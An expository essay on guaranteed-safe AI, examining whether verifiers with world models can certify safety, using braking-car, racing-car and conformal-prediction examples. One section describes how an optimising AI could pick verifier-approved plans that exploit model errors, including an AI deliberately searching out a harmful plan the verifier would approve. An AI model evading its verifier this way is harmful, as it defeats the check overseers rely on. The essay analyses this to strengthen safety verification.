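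Engineers have also been able to learn from repeated failures. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. Engineers had many collapses to explain, and better theory has since reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Carmakers can collect evidence in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that after a million miles without an intervention, a car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure.

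Widespread use of an AI would produce plenty of evidence about small, frequent harms but very little about the largest harms, which are the main reason for wanting a guarantee and are too dangerous to learn about by trial and error. Evidence from past use may also go out of date quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that conditions will shift, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

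The safety specification can also be wrong, even if the world model is perfect. The ACAS Xu property φ3 was correct but too weak to prevent collisions, and a general AI would need specifications for much vaguer ideas, such as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can often find a measurable substitute that normally tracks harm well, but that it may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. They suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict, though people would still have to decide which was right.

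### Choosing plans that exploit the model's errors

Optimisation can worsen errors in the world model in a similar way. In the gate that Ammann and Goldhaber describe, the verifier checks plans that an AI proposes, and the AI searches for plans it expects to work well rather than proposing them at random.

Suppose there are a million candidate plans and 1% of them are unsafe. The verifier approves every safe plan, but because of errors in its world model it also approves 1 in 1,000 of the unsafe ones. It therefore approves 990,000 safe plans and 10 unsafe ones. If the AI picked an approved plan at random, it would choose an unsafe one about 1 time in 100,000, which might be an acceptable risk.

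If the AI instead picks the approved plan with the highest predicted reward, the risk depends on whether the ten unsafe plans tend to score higher than the rest. If they do not, the risk is still about 1 in 100,000. To see how quickly it can rise, assume that predicted rewards follow a bell curve, and that the ten unsafe plans follow the same curve shifted upwards:

| How much higher the unsafe plans score on average | Chance that the top-scoring plan is unsafe |
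|---|---|
| No higher | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 standard deviation | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 2 standard deviations | about 1 in 40 |
| 3 standard deviations | about 3 in 10 |
| 5 standard deviations | more than 99 in 100 |

A more thorough search also increases the risk. With a billion candidate plans in the same proportions, a shift of one standard deviation gives a risk of about 1 in 370 instead of 1 in 1,200. The verifier and its error rate are the same in every case.

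These numbers are illustrative, and how strongly reward correlates with model error in a real system is an empirical question. There is reason to expect some connection, though, because a plan often looks better when it uses up more of the safety margin, and plans with little margin fail if the model is slightly wrong.

The braking car is an extreme example of this. Suppose the planner earns more reward for a shorter trip, so it brakes as late as the verifier allows. The car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, and the world model assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s², so the verifier approves any plan that starts braking at least 10 m away. The planner therefore starts braking at exactly 10 m. If the brakes deliver only 4.9 m/s², the car needs 10.2 m to stop and hits the obstacle every time. A car that started braking at a random point between 10 and 50 m away would crash on about 1 trip in 200.

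Some evidence from verified networks suggests that searching can find failures that random sampling misses. In the ACAS Xu study, Bak and Tran's backward search found a collision at a speed where 150 million random simulations had found none. They were deliberately looking for collisions, whereas an ordinary planner would come across unsafe plans only while looking for something else. But an AI that knew where the verifier's world model was wrong and wanted a harmful plan approved could search for one just as deliberately.

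Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system can satisfy its safety specification completely, partly to relieve optimisation pressure. Once the AI has satisfied it, it gains nothing by pushing further, but the task itself still creates pressure, for example by rewarding a shorter trip. Choosing at random among approved plans would also reduce the effect, bringing the risk back to 1 in 100,000, but most of those plans would be much less useful than the best one.

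Another option is to make the world model more cautious. If it allows for decelerations as low as 4 m/s², the planner has to start braking at least 12.5 m from the obstacle, which is enough on the wet road too. But the planner will start braking at exactly 12.5 m, so the car will crash on any road where the brakes deliver less than 4 m/s².

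## Can a deliberately pessimistic world model make up for its errors?

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI reply that errors in a world model do no harm if they all make the model more pessimistic than reality. If a car is safe on a road assumed to have less grip than the real one, it is also safe on the real road, and nobody has to measure the actual grip precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for conservative models, which allow at least everything that can really happen.

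### Why safety in the model carries over

A conservative model can leave out most of the world. Let x be the complete state of the real car, including the temperature of its tyres and the texture of the asphalt under them. Let a(x) be the set of model states that describe x. For the braking car there is only one, the pair (distance, speed). Let f(x) contain every state the real car could be in a tenth of a second later, and let g(s) contain every state that the model allows a tenth of a second after s. Under full braking, g might let the speed fall by anything from 0.4 to 0.5 m/s, which corresponds to a deceleration of 4 to 5 m/s². The model is a sound abstraction of the car if, for every x,

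a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x))

where applying a function to a set means applying it to each member and collecting the results. In words, if you let the real car move and then describe it, you never get a description that you could not also reach by describing the car first and then moving within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues define the same condition for systems with probabilities, which this version omits.

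The proof that safety carries over takes three steps:

1. After one time step, the real car's description lies in g(a(x)), by the definition.
2. If the description after n steps lies in the set that the model reaches in n steps, the definition applies again from wherever the real car is. The description after n + 1 steps therefore lies in the set that the model reaches in n + 1 steps.
3. If the model reaches no unsafe state within the horizon, the real car's description is never unsafe either. The real car is then safe, as long as every unsafe real state has an unsafe description.

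The condition at the end of step 3 is easy to overlook. If "unsafe" includes injuring a passenger by braking too hard, distance and speed alone can't express that injury, so a proof about them doesn't rule it out.

The converse also holds. If the real car can reach a combination of distance and speed that the model excludes, a verifier will certify that the car never reaches it, and the certificate will be false. A model that people can trust for every specification about distance and speed must therefore cover everything the real car can do to those two quantities. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), which builds such models for real machines, calls this coverage "necessary and sufficient" for transferring safety properties.

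A model used to check a single specification only has to be pessimistic in the direction that matters for it. Good tyres on a dry road may brake at more than 5 m/s², which the model above excludes, but a guarantee that the car will stop before an obstacle still holds, because harder braking only stops the car sooner. But the same error is dangerous for a driver following close behind. The safe direction of error depends on the specification, so a model for general use has to cover both directions.

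It also matters whether a model covers each moment separately or whole sequences of events. Suppose that in a model, a push sends a pendulum to the left or to the right, where it stays. A real pendulum that crosses from left to right is, at every moment, somewhere the model allows, but the model would support a false proof that the pendulum never changes sides. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes three increasingly strict kinds of coverage. The weakest covers the outputs at each moment, which is enough to prove that a system never hits a wall. The next covers whole sequences of outputs, and the strictest also covers the sequence of internal states. In tests on a simulated pendulum, models that covered each moment reproduced none of the new motions from start to finish.

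### What caution costs the braking car

If the model allows any deceleration from 4 to 5 m/s², the car travelling at 10 m/s is guaranteed to stop within 13 m but not within 12 m. If the engineer also wants to cover ice, on which the brakes might deliver only 2 m/s², the car needs 100/4 = 25 m to stop.

The table shows the effect of lowering the assumed minimum further. The last column gives the highest speed from which the car can stop if its sensors see 20 m ahead.

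| Lowest deceleration the model allows | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Top speed with a 20 m view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 100 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 0 m/s² | no distance is enough | 0 m/s |

The model in the last row is sound because it covers every road and even complete brake failure, but under that model a car is safe only if it stays parked. Soundness alone is easy to achieve in a world model, just as a verifier can be sound by always returning "unknown".

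Allowing for ice also slows the car on dry roads. If it can see 20 m ahead, it has to drive 37% slower than a car whose proof assumes braking at 5 m/s². Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by making the assumed braking range depend on conditions, for example by allowing for ice only when the air is cold. The proof then relies on the thermometer being accurate and on roads never being icy above the chosen temperature.

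Researchers have used the same idea for errors in perception. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lets the error bound vary with the system's state. On mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to climb a hill, this gave a significantly smaller set of states the car might reach than bounds that depended only on time did. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to a small racing car that steers by LiDAR.

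Caution also tends to accumulate when people build a model out of parts. Suppose two cars drive at 10 m/s, one behind the other, and both brake fully at the same instant. Each decelerates at somewhere between 4 and 5 m/s². If the model treats the cars separately, the worst case is a leader that stops in 10 m and a follower that needs 12.5 m, so they must keep 2.5 m apart. But if the cars are on the same road and only grip varies, they slow down at the same rate and need no gap. The model is sound either way, and the extra 2.5 m comes entirely from treating the two decelerations as independent.

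*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for real brakes. The team ran a car's brake system on a test bench, fitted one model to the hydraulics and another to the friction, and joined them. They prove that joining two conservative models always gives a conservative model of the whole, which lets different teams work on different parts. The joined model predicted a wider range of braking torque than a single model of the complete system, partly because the team had fitted the two uncertainties separately and partly because the single model used more knowledge of the physics.

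Stricter kinds of coverage also require larger sets. On a simulated quadrotor, Lützow and colleagues found that covering whole sequences of outputs needed sets only about 1% larger than covering each moment separately. Covering the internal states as well needed sets 1.67 times as large in each output dimension.

These figures describe how much wider the predictions become, and neither study measured how much worse a machine performs as a result. A wider prediction does not hurt performance if all of it is still safe, but it can rule out a task completely if one edge of it touches the unsafe region. For the braking car, the loss is easy to calculate because stopping distance is inversely proportional to deceleration. For most systems, measuring it would require building the cautious controller and comparing it with an ordinary one.

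### Pessimism about probabilities

Often the uncertain quantity is a probability. Engineers commonly model a system that makes a sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process, which must specify the exact probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey a version in which the probabilities for each state and action only have to lie within a stated uncertainty set. In the simplest case, the interval Markov decision process, every probability has a lower and an upper limit.

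A verifier can compute the guaranteed probability of staying safe by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Let Vₙ(s) be that probability with n steps left in state s. It is 0 in unsafe states, and V₀ is 1 in all the others. For safe states,

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over actions, min over permitted probabilities p, of Σ p(s′)·Vₙ(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The system picks the best action, and the calculation then uses the worst probabilities the intervals permit.

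Suppose a delivery robot's chance of failing at each step is between 0.01 and 0.03, and we want a guarantee over 10 steps. The worst case is 0.03 at every step, so the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. If the true chance of failure is 0.01, the probability of safety is about 0.90, much higher than the certificate guarantees.

If a regulator requires 0.9, the upper end of the interval has to come down to about 0.0105. The lower end makes no difference. A longer horizon reduces this limit, to about 0.00105 over 100 steps. Better knowledge of the robot would help, but a faster verifier would not, because the calculation is already exact.

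Now suppose the true chance of failure is 0.05 per step. The real probability of safety is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the certificate for 0.74 is void. The arithmetic was correct, but the interval did not contain the true failure rate. A model that is slightly too optimistic gives no guarantee, not even a weaker one, because the certificate doesn't indicate how far the true rate lies outside the interval.

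Worst-case reasoning also changes which actions a system prefers. Suppose the robot can take a new route, with a failure chance between 0.005 and 0.03 per step, or a familiar one, with a failure chance between 0.018 and 0.02. A planner that uses the midpoints chooses the new route, at 0.0175 against 0.019. A planner that assumes the worst chooses the familiar route, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.82 (0.98¹⁰) of completing ten steps without failure, instead of 0.74. This partly answers the earlier worry that an AI will find plans that exploit the model's errors, because a plan scores badly if the model is very uncertain about it. This protection only works if the intervals are wide where the model is wrong.

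### People as sets of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues go further than intervals. They formally define a world model as a function from a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. An ordinary probabilistic model is the special case in which the set has one member. Such a set is called a credal set in the theory of imprecise probability. A guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, which is how the proposal handles Knightian uncertainty.

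The sets of possible behaviours that they suggest for people follow the same idea. Their term is nondeterminism, which here is different from randomness. A random model of a pedestrian gives a probability that she steps into the road, while a nondeterministic model only lists it as something she might do. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe whether or not she does. The model stays readable because it doesn't try to explain her choices.

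They cite Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on nondeterminism. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making in which every hypothesis is, roughly, a set of distributions and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result. A hypothesis can then describe only part of the world. For example, it can specify that every second coin toss lands heads and leave the other tosses entirely open. That suits an agent whose surroundings are too large for it to describe completely, but the theory doesn't specify how large the sets should be.

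If the sets are too large, the system may do very little. Suppose the model lets a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s at any moment. Someone standing a metre from the car's lane could be in it half a second later. A car with speed v and guaranteed deceleration a can avoid hitting her if it is more than v²/(2a) metres away, because it can stop, or less than v/2 metres away, because it will have passed before she arrives. These ranges cover every distance only if v²/(2a) ≤ v/2, or v ≤ a. With a = 4 m/s², the car must therefore slow to 4 m/s, about 14 km/h, whenever it passes someone standing a metre from its lane. For someone 10 cm from the lane, the limit is 0.4 m/s.

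Drivers go much faster than this because they expect pedestrians to look before crossing. Adding that expectation to the model allows normal speeds, but the model is then wrong about pedestrians who don't look.

If a world model allows a person to respond to any message with any action, no message from an AI that talks to people can be shown to be safe. Even after a weather forecast, the model allows the reader to hurt someone. Sending no message can't be shown to be safe either, since people may do harm without one. Measuring harm relative to what would have happened without the AI, as in Ammann's example of a specification for a power grid, doesn't solve this on its own. Unless the model links what a person does after reading the forecast to what they would do without it, the worst case is that they do harm after reading it but would have done none otherwise.

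With a set of distributions, a modeller could make a less extreme assumption, such as that any one reply leads to serious harm with a probability of at most one in a million. Over ten million conversations, that permits up to ten cases on average. To guarantee at least a 90% chance of no cases, the limit would have to be about one in 100 million per conversation. Someone would have to defend that limit for every kind of person and every kind of message, including messages the AI chose for their effect.

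Nondeterminism is more useful where people's choices have limited consequences. A model of an electricity grid can let every household switch its appliances on and off at any time, without a theory of why people do so, because each household's connection limits how much power it can draw. The drawback is that a model that leaves a million homes with 10-kilowatt connections entirely free has to allow for all of them drawing the maximum at once.

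Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing models to make pessimism less restrictive. In their example of a self-driving car, the main system has to satisfy the full specification in the situations people have modelled. Outside them, a backup system maintains a smaller core specification, using a world model with weaker assumptions. This works well if the core specification is modest, such as braking fully as soon as anyone enters the lane. If it is "never hit anyone", the main system must always leave the backup enough room to succeed. The possibility that a pedestrian steps out at any moment then limits the main system's speed too, which brings the car back to 14 km/h.

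### Adding the reflections to the racing car's proof

The racing car is a good test of whether people can repair a model after finding its error, in this case the missing reflections. Ivanov, who had led the original experiment, returned to the problem with other researchers in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023).

They kept the geometric formula for the LiDAR and added a neural network that predicts, from the car's position and the ideal scan, which of the 21 rays will bounce away. The model sets those rays to the 5-metre maximum, as the real sensor does. They also gave the car a denoiser, a network that tries to recover the ideal scan and passes the result to the original controller. They trained both networks on recordings of 115 runs from the original experiment. The recordings did not include the car's position,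 so the team estimated it from the scans.

They used Verisig again to prove that, with one of the original controllers, the car gets around the right-hand turn in seven seconds without crashing. As in the original proofs, the car may start anywhere in a 20-centimetre band, but here it has to face exactly straight ahead. The proof stops shortly after the turn because the recordings end there.

The proof took a lot of computation. The original proofs for the best controllers split the starting band into slices of 0.5 centimetres. This one started with slices of 0.0025 centimetres, 200 times thinner, and split some of them again when verification took more than a day. The resulting 8,236 slices took about three hours each on average, so one process working through them in turn would have needed about 2.8 years. When the verifier could not determine whether the model would reflect a ray, it had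 to follow both possibilities, and an average slice produced about seven branches.

The new model uses more information than the old one, but it isn't really pessimistic, because the team trained the network to predict reflections accurately rather than to allow for every reflection that might occur. Controllers should crash at least as often in a conservative model as in the real hallway, but in this one they sometimes crashed far less often. One controller was safe in 4 of 10 real runs but in 88% of simulated runs with the reflections added. Another crashed in every real run but was safe in 29% of the simulated ones. The match was much closer for the controller in the proof, which was safe in 9 of 10 real runs and 92% of simulated ones.

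On average, the controllers also steered almost the same way on modelled scans as on real ones, but in the worst cases the difference was as large as the steering's full 30-degree range. The team trained the network on all 115 runs, keeping none for testing, and left trials of the verified system on the real car to future work. Waite and colleagues consider the model good enough to make verification meaningful. That seems plausible for this controller in this hallway, but the proof doesn't meet the condition for carrying over to the real car.

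The prover's limits mattered here too. The network in the proof predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87% of scans. Larger networks reached 98% and 100% on the same data, but the team was also looking for the largest network that Verisig could handle. A truly pessimistic model would have made the proof harder still, because every additional ray that might or might not reflect can double the number of branches. Pessimism can therefore increase computing time as well as reduce performance.

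### Errors nobody has thought of

Engineers usually widen a model around the errors they already know about. The F1/10 team could have allowed every ray to be wrong by 10 centimetres, which would have been sensible for an imperfect sensor. But a reflected ray that should report 1.5 metres reports 5, and that 3.5-metre error is far outside the allowance. The same crashes would have happened despite a valid proof for the more cautious model.

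The brake tests show the problem on a smaller scale. The team recorded eight braking runs, some on wet or corroded surfaces, and fitted the model's error allowances to six of them. The model then covered the other two, but this was a fairly easy test because both were ordinary dry runs and the six had included harder conditions. The team then doubled one setting of the pressure controller and braked again. The brakes responded faster, and the measurements left the predicted range for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. To cover the new run, the model's allowance for errors in pressure build-up had to grow by about 30%, and its allowance for torque errors to 2.7 times its old size.

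For changes like this, Lützow and colleagues recommend immediately widening the allowances by a margin based on engineering judgement, then refitting them once new measurements arrive. They acknowledge that there is no statistical guarantee until then. Adding 50% to each allowance would have seemed careful, but the torque allowance would still have been too small. This team also knew they had a reason to check, because they had changed the controller themselves.

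A better reply is to limit effects instead of listing causes. A model that allows any deceleration down to 2 m/s² covers ice, oil, wet leaves and worn brake pads, even if nobody thought of them, as long as none of them reduces the deceleration further. For the LiDAR, the equivalent is letting up to five of the 21 rays return any value. This covers reflective walls, dirt on the sensor and faults that nobody has identified, provided they affect no more than five rays at a time, but it means considering 27,896 possible sets of faulty rays at every reading. Allowing all 21 rays to fail would cover every sensor fault, but then the car might receive no information about the walls, and no controller could be proved to make the turn.

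This is a strong reply when a few measurable quantities capture everything that can go wrong. It doesn't help with quantities the model leaves out. For example, the braking model assumes the obstacle stands still, so no allowance for poor grip will protect a car from an obstacle rolling towards it. A general AI could affect the world through a very large number of quantities, and no one has a list of them.

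Even for the car, the weakest braking the model allows for must be above zero, or the car can't move. The model therefore excludes complete brake failure, which does sometimes happen. Engineers can justify this only with evidence that such failures are rare enough, and making the model more pessimistic can't provide that evidence.

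## Can the error of a world model be measured and bounded?

Every world model that lets the car move leaves something out, so a useful guarantee has to allow for the model sometimes being wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to do this. Take a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation, and suppose a verifier has proved that it is safe for n steps in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

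(1 − ε)ⁿ

An error rate would then be enough to turn a proof about a model into a guarantee about the world. The formula is easy to prove, but justifying a value for ε is much harder.

### From an error rate to a guarantee

At a single step, ε is 1 minus the overlap between the model's probability distribution and the real one. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For example, if the model gives the brakes a 99% chance of working and the real chance is 98.5%, the overlap is 0.985 + 0.01 = 0.995, so ε is 0.005.

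Now imagine running the model and the real world side by side, with the same random draw for both as far as possible:

1. With probability at least 1 − ε, draw the next state from the overlap and use it in both runs. Otherwise, draw the two next states separately from what is left of each distribution. Each run still follows its own probabilities.
2. As long as the runs are identical, the policy has seen the same history in both and takes the same action, so step 1 applies again. The chance that the runs are still identical after n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
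3. The real run can be unsafe only if the modelled run is unsafe or the two have separated.

If the probability of an unsafe run in the model is δ, it follows that

P(unsafe in reality) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Mathematicians call this a coupling argument. The footnote covers the case δ = 0. Some models list the possible next states without giving probabilities. For these, ε is the chance that the real next state is missing from the list. The same result holds because the proof covers every run that stays on the list.

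The table gives the guaranteed probability of safety when δ = 0. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is 100 seconds of driving, and 100,000 steps is a little under three hours.

| Chance of a model error per step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.990 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

We can also use the formula to compare the gains from a better prover and a better model. If a certificate allows a 1% chance of harm in the model over 1,000 steps, and ε is 10⁻⁴, the bound on the real chance of harm is about 10.5%. A perfect prover that reduced the 1% to zero would only lower this bound to 9.5%, while a model with a tenth of the error rate would lower it to 2%.

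No better bound is possible without knowing more about the errors. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) constructs a worst case that also applies here. In this case, the model predicts that a machine in a good state stays there forever, but the real machine moves to a bad state with probability ε at every step and never recovers. The chance that the real machine is still in the good state after n steps is exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ.

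For most systems, though, the bound is pessimistic because it treats every model error as a safety failure. For example, the network that Waite and colleagues used to predict the racing car's reflections got 87% of scans entirely right. If we treat each of the other scans as a model error, ε is 0.13. Over the 70 decisions of a seven-second run, the bound guarantees only a 0.87⁷⁰ probability of safety, or about 0.006%. The real car was safe in 9 of 10 runs, since a few wrong rays usually make little difference to the steering. A better guarantee would have to distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, which requires knowing what the errors are.

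### Which steps the error rate has to cover

The ε in the formula bounds the chance of error at every step, whatever has happened before, under the actions that the certified policy takes. The average error over past data can be very different. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse robot that trained mostly in one corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data doesn't include the forklifts that drive there.

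Suppose the robot has recorded a million steps, 100 of them in the shortcut, and the model was wrong in all 100 and nowhere else. The model's average error rate is 10⁻⁴, which would give a 90% guarantee over 1,000 steps under the old policy. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a new policy that takes the shortcut on every trip, because the model will be wrong at every step there.

An average error rate is less of a problem if it is measured while running the certified policy itself. If the average rate is ε per step, the chance of at least one error in n steps is at most nε, so the policy is safe with probability at least 1 − nε. This is almost the same as (1 − ε)ⁿ when nε is small. The bound still averages over all trips, though, and a trip on a foggy day may be much riskier.

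Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, has a standard result of the same kind called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to bound how much a policy's total reward in a model can differ from its total reward in reality. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and counts for a little less the later it comes, by a factor γ per step. The total is then at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. If the model predicts rewards correctly and ε limits its errors about the next state, the original lemma bounds the difference by

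γε/(1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr found that the original proof overestimates how errors add up, because it lets the total probability that the model gets wrong exceed 1. They track the overlap between the two runs, as in the coupling argument, and show that at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of it remains after t steps. Their bound for the same case is about 50, and they prove that it is the best possible.

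*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) emphasises that the original bound grows with the square of the horizon, because an early error can make the policy lose all its later reward. A bound on the chance of harm grows only in proportion to the horizon, since a single failure is enough to make a run unsafe. The survey also gives a version of the lemma that uses the error averaged over past data and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

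If ε holds for every situation and every action, the bounds hold for any policy, including one that an optimiser chose because it exploits the model's errors. This is a strong reason to want such an ε, but measurements normally give only an average error for one policy.

### How many steps it takes

The simplest evidence for a bound on a world model's error rate is a test in which the model makes no errors. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of N independent steps without an error is (1 − ε)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when ε is about 3/N, so after N error-free steps we can be 95% confident that ε is no higher than about 3/N. Showing that ε is at most 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million error-free steps.

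At ten steps a second, that is 83 hours, which a test team could easily manage. But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and represent what the policy will meet later. Two steps a tenth of a second apart on the same road are nearly the same test, and if the model fails only in fog, 83 hours of clear weather won't reveal the failure.

Counting whole trips is safer than counting steps, because it doesn't matter how strongly the steps within a trip depend on each other. If 3,000 trips of 1,000 steps each contain no error, and the trips are a random sample of those the policy will make, then at most about one trip in 1,000 contains an error.

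If the certified policy completes 3,000 trips without a crash, an observer can conclude that it crashes on at most about one trip in 1,000, without using a model or a proof. A model is therefore useful only if measuring its error supports conclusions that direct testing could not. This can happen in two ways. First, the same measurements can be reused for many policies, as long as they cover the situations and actions that each policy involves. Second, engineers can find a model's errors without causing harm, for example by comparing predicted and measured stopping distances on an empty track. This second advantage is the main reason to prefer a model for the most serious harms, which nobody can safely test.

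Stricter targets soon require very long tests. Limiting the chance of a model error over 1,000 steps to one in a million requires an ε of about 10⁻⁹. Showing that ε is this small takes three billion error-free steps, or about nine and a half years at ten steps a second.

Probabilistic models are even harder to test, because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. If a model gives the brakes a 1% chance of failing and they fail, the model may still be right. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from one of 1.0001%, a difference of 10⁻⁶, would take around ten billion trials, because with far fewer, random variation in the number of failures would hide the difference. A model that only lists what is possible is easier to refute, because one outcome outside the list is enough.

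### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, an engineer chooses an acceptable error rate α, then uses data to decide how wide a margin to put around the model's predictions. For example, the engineer might measure how far the model's predictions were from the real outcomes on 99 recorded steps not used in training, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error, and the error at the next step will be within it with a probability of at least 95%. With n recorded steps, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

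This works for any model, because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A bad model gets a wide margin. But the new step must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 steps is equally likely. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), which calibrates a threshold for switching a robot to a fallback controller before it spills a bottle, describes this as a mild assumption. It is mild for a classifier that labels photographs from a fixed collection, but much stronger for a controller, because the controller's actions determine which situations come next.

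Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, used conformal prediction to plan safely with a learned world model. Their system converts camera images into short lists of numbers, predicts how an action will change those numbers, and plans using only them. Because an error at any step could make the plan fail, they divide the acceptable failure probability among the steps. For a 5% chance of failure over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%. This requires at least 399 calibration steps, and with fewer the error margin is infinite. The planner then searches for a plan that stays safe for every error within the margins.

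In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. The planner with margins kept to the limit in 94% of runs, while versions without margins did so in 31% at best. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the figures were 100% with margins and 78% without. In a third task, both kinds of planner were safe in every run. Allowing for model error clearly helped, but Nath and colleagues tried only about 35 starting positions per task, and 35 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%. Their hardware trials with the rope tested the planner without margins.

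Their guarantee assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this, they collected the calibration data from runs with random starts and goals. However, the planner chooses its actions by optimising within the model, which can favour actions that the model predicts badly. Nath and colleagues therefore also restrict plans to a region that resembles the calibration data. In the planner without margins, this restriction raised the safety rate from 25% to 31% with the cube but lowered it from 78% to 69% with the rope.

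Dividing the failure probability among the steps gives a looser bound than necessary if errors tend to occur together. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also offers a single bound for the whole trajectory, which is more efficient but requires every calibration example to be a complete trajectory.

Other methods adjust the margin during operation, widening it when errors exceed it and narrowing it when they don't. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proves a bound for one of these, again on the assumption that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration set. With high probability, the fraction of steps in which the error exceeds the margin is at most

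α + α′ + r

where α is the target rate, α′ is a tolerance from the calibration, and r shrinks as the run gets longer. With plausible settings (α = 5%, α′ = 1% and r = 2% for a run of 1,000 steps), this allows up to 80 steps with errors beyond the margin. A car can crash in one of them. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, likewise prove coverage in the long run for a controller that keeps learning, and test it on a simulated quadcopter. Long-run guarantees suit harms that people can average, such as wasted fuel, better than they suit irreversible ones.

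A margin also doesn't describe what happens outside it. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set can contain most outcomes and still miss an unlikely region far from the rest. The racing car's reflected rays were errors of this type. If they made up 1% of readings, a set that covers 99% could leave them all out.

### Checking recordings against the model

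In conformance testing, the engineer first sets the range of behaviour the model allows, then checks whether recorded behaviour stays within it. The engineer starts the model in the recorded state, gives it the recorded inputs, and compares the result with what the machine did. One recording outside the predicted range shows that the model is not conservative, unless the measurement was wrong.

In tests of car brakes, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues fitted a model to six braking runs, and it also covered two others. Even if those two runs were a random sample of future braking, we could be 95% confident only that the model covers at least 22% of such runs. To show with the same confidence that it covers at least 99%, the team would need 299 new random runs, all covered by the model.

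Conformance tests are more valuable as attempts to refute a model. If the F1/10 team had pushed the car through the uncovered hallway by hand and compared each scan with the geometric formula, the reflections would have been obvious before any controller crashed. Prior knowledge can also let a few tests cover more conditions. If stopping distance always increases with speed, load and water on the road, engineers can test the fastest, heaviest car on the wettest permitted road, and a pass covers every milder combination. Engineers have to rely on physics for the assumption that stopping distance increases with all three, because the test does not establish it.

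Statistical conclusions from conformance tests, like those from conformal prediction, rely on future runs resembling the recorded ones. If the system enters a new kind of situation, neither method gives a valid error rate for that situation.

### Learned models with a measured error

It would help to know how far a measured error can be trusted once the policy changes. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove a result about this for a learned world model. They measure two average errors on data from the old policy, one in the predicted rewards (L₁) and one in the predicted next states (L₂). The difference between a new policy's total reward in the model and in reality is then at most

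E · (L₁/γ + K·L₂) / (1/D − γ)

E is the average length of an episode, and K depends on how sharply the model's predictions change between similar states. D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action. The result requires that D is less than 1/γ and that the new policy takes no action that the old one never took.

This is progress because it gives a bound for a new policy without any data from that policy. But the new policy has to be very similar to the old one. With γ = 0.99, it can't make any action more than about 1% more likely than the old policy does. Even within that range, the bound has already doubled by the time D reaches 1.005.

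The constants are also large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last 1,000 steps on average, and γ is 0.99. Suppose the model predicts every next state perfectly and its reward predictions are off by only 0.001 on average. The formula then allows a difference of 101 for an unchanged policy, although the total reward can't exceed 100. The bound would become useful only with smaller errors, shorter episodes or a smaller γ.

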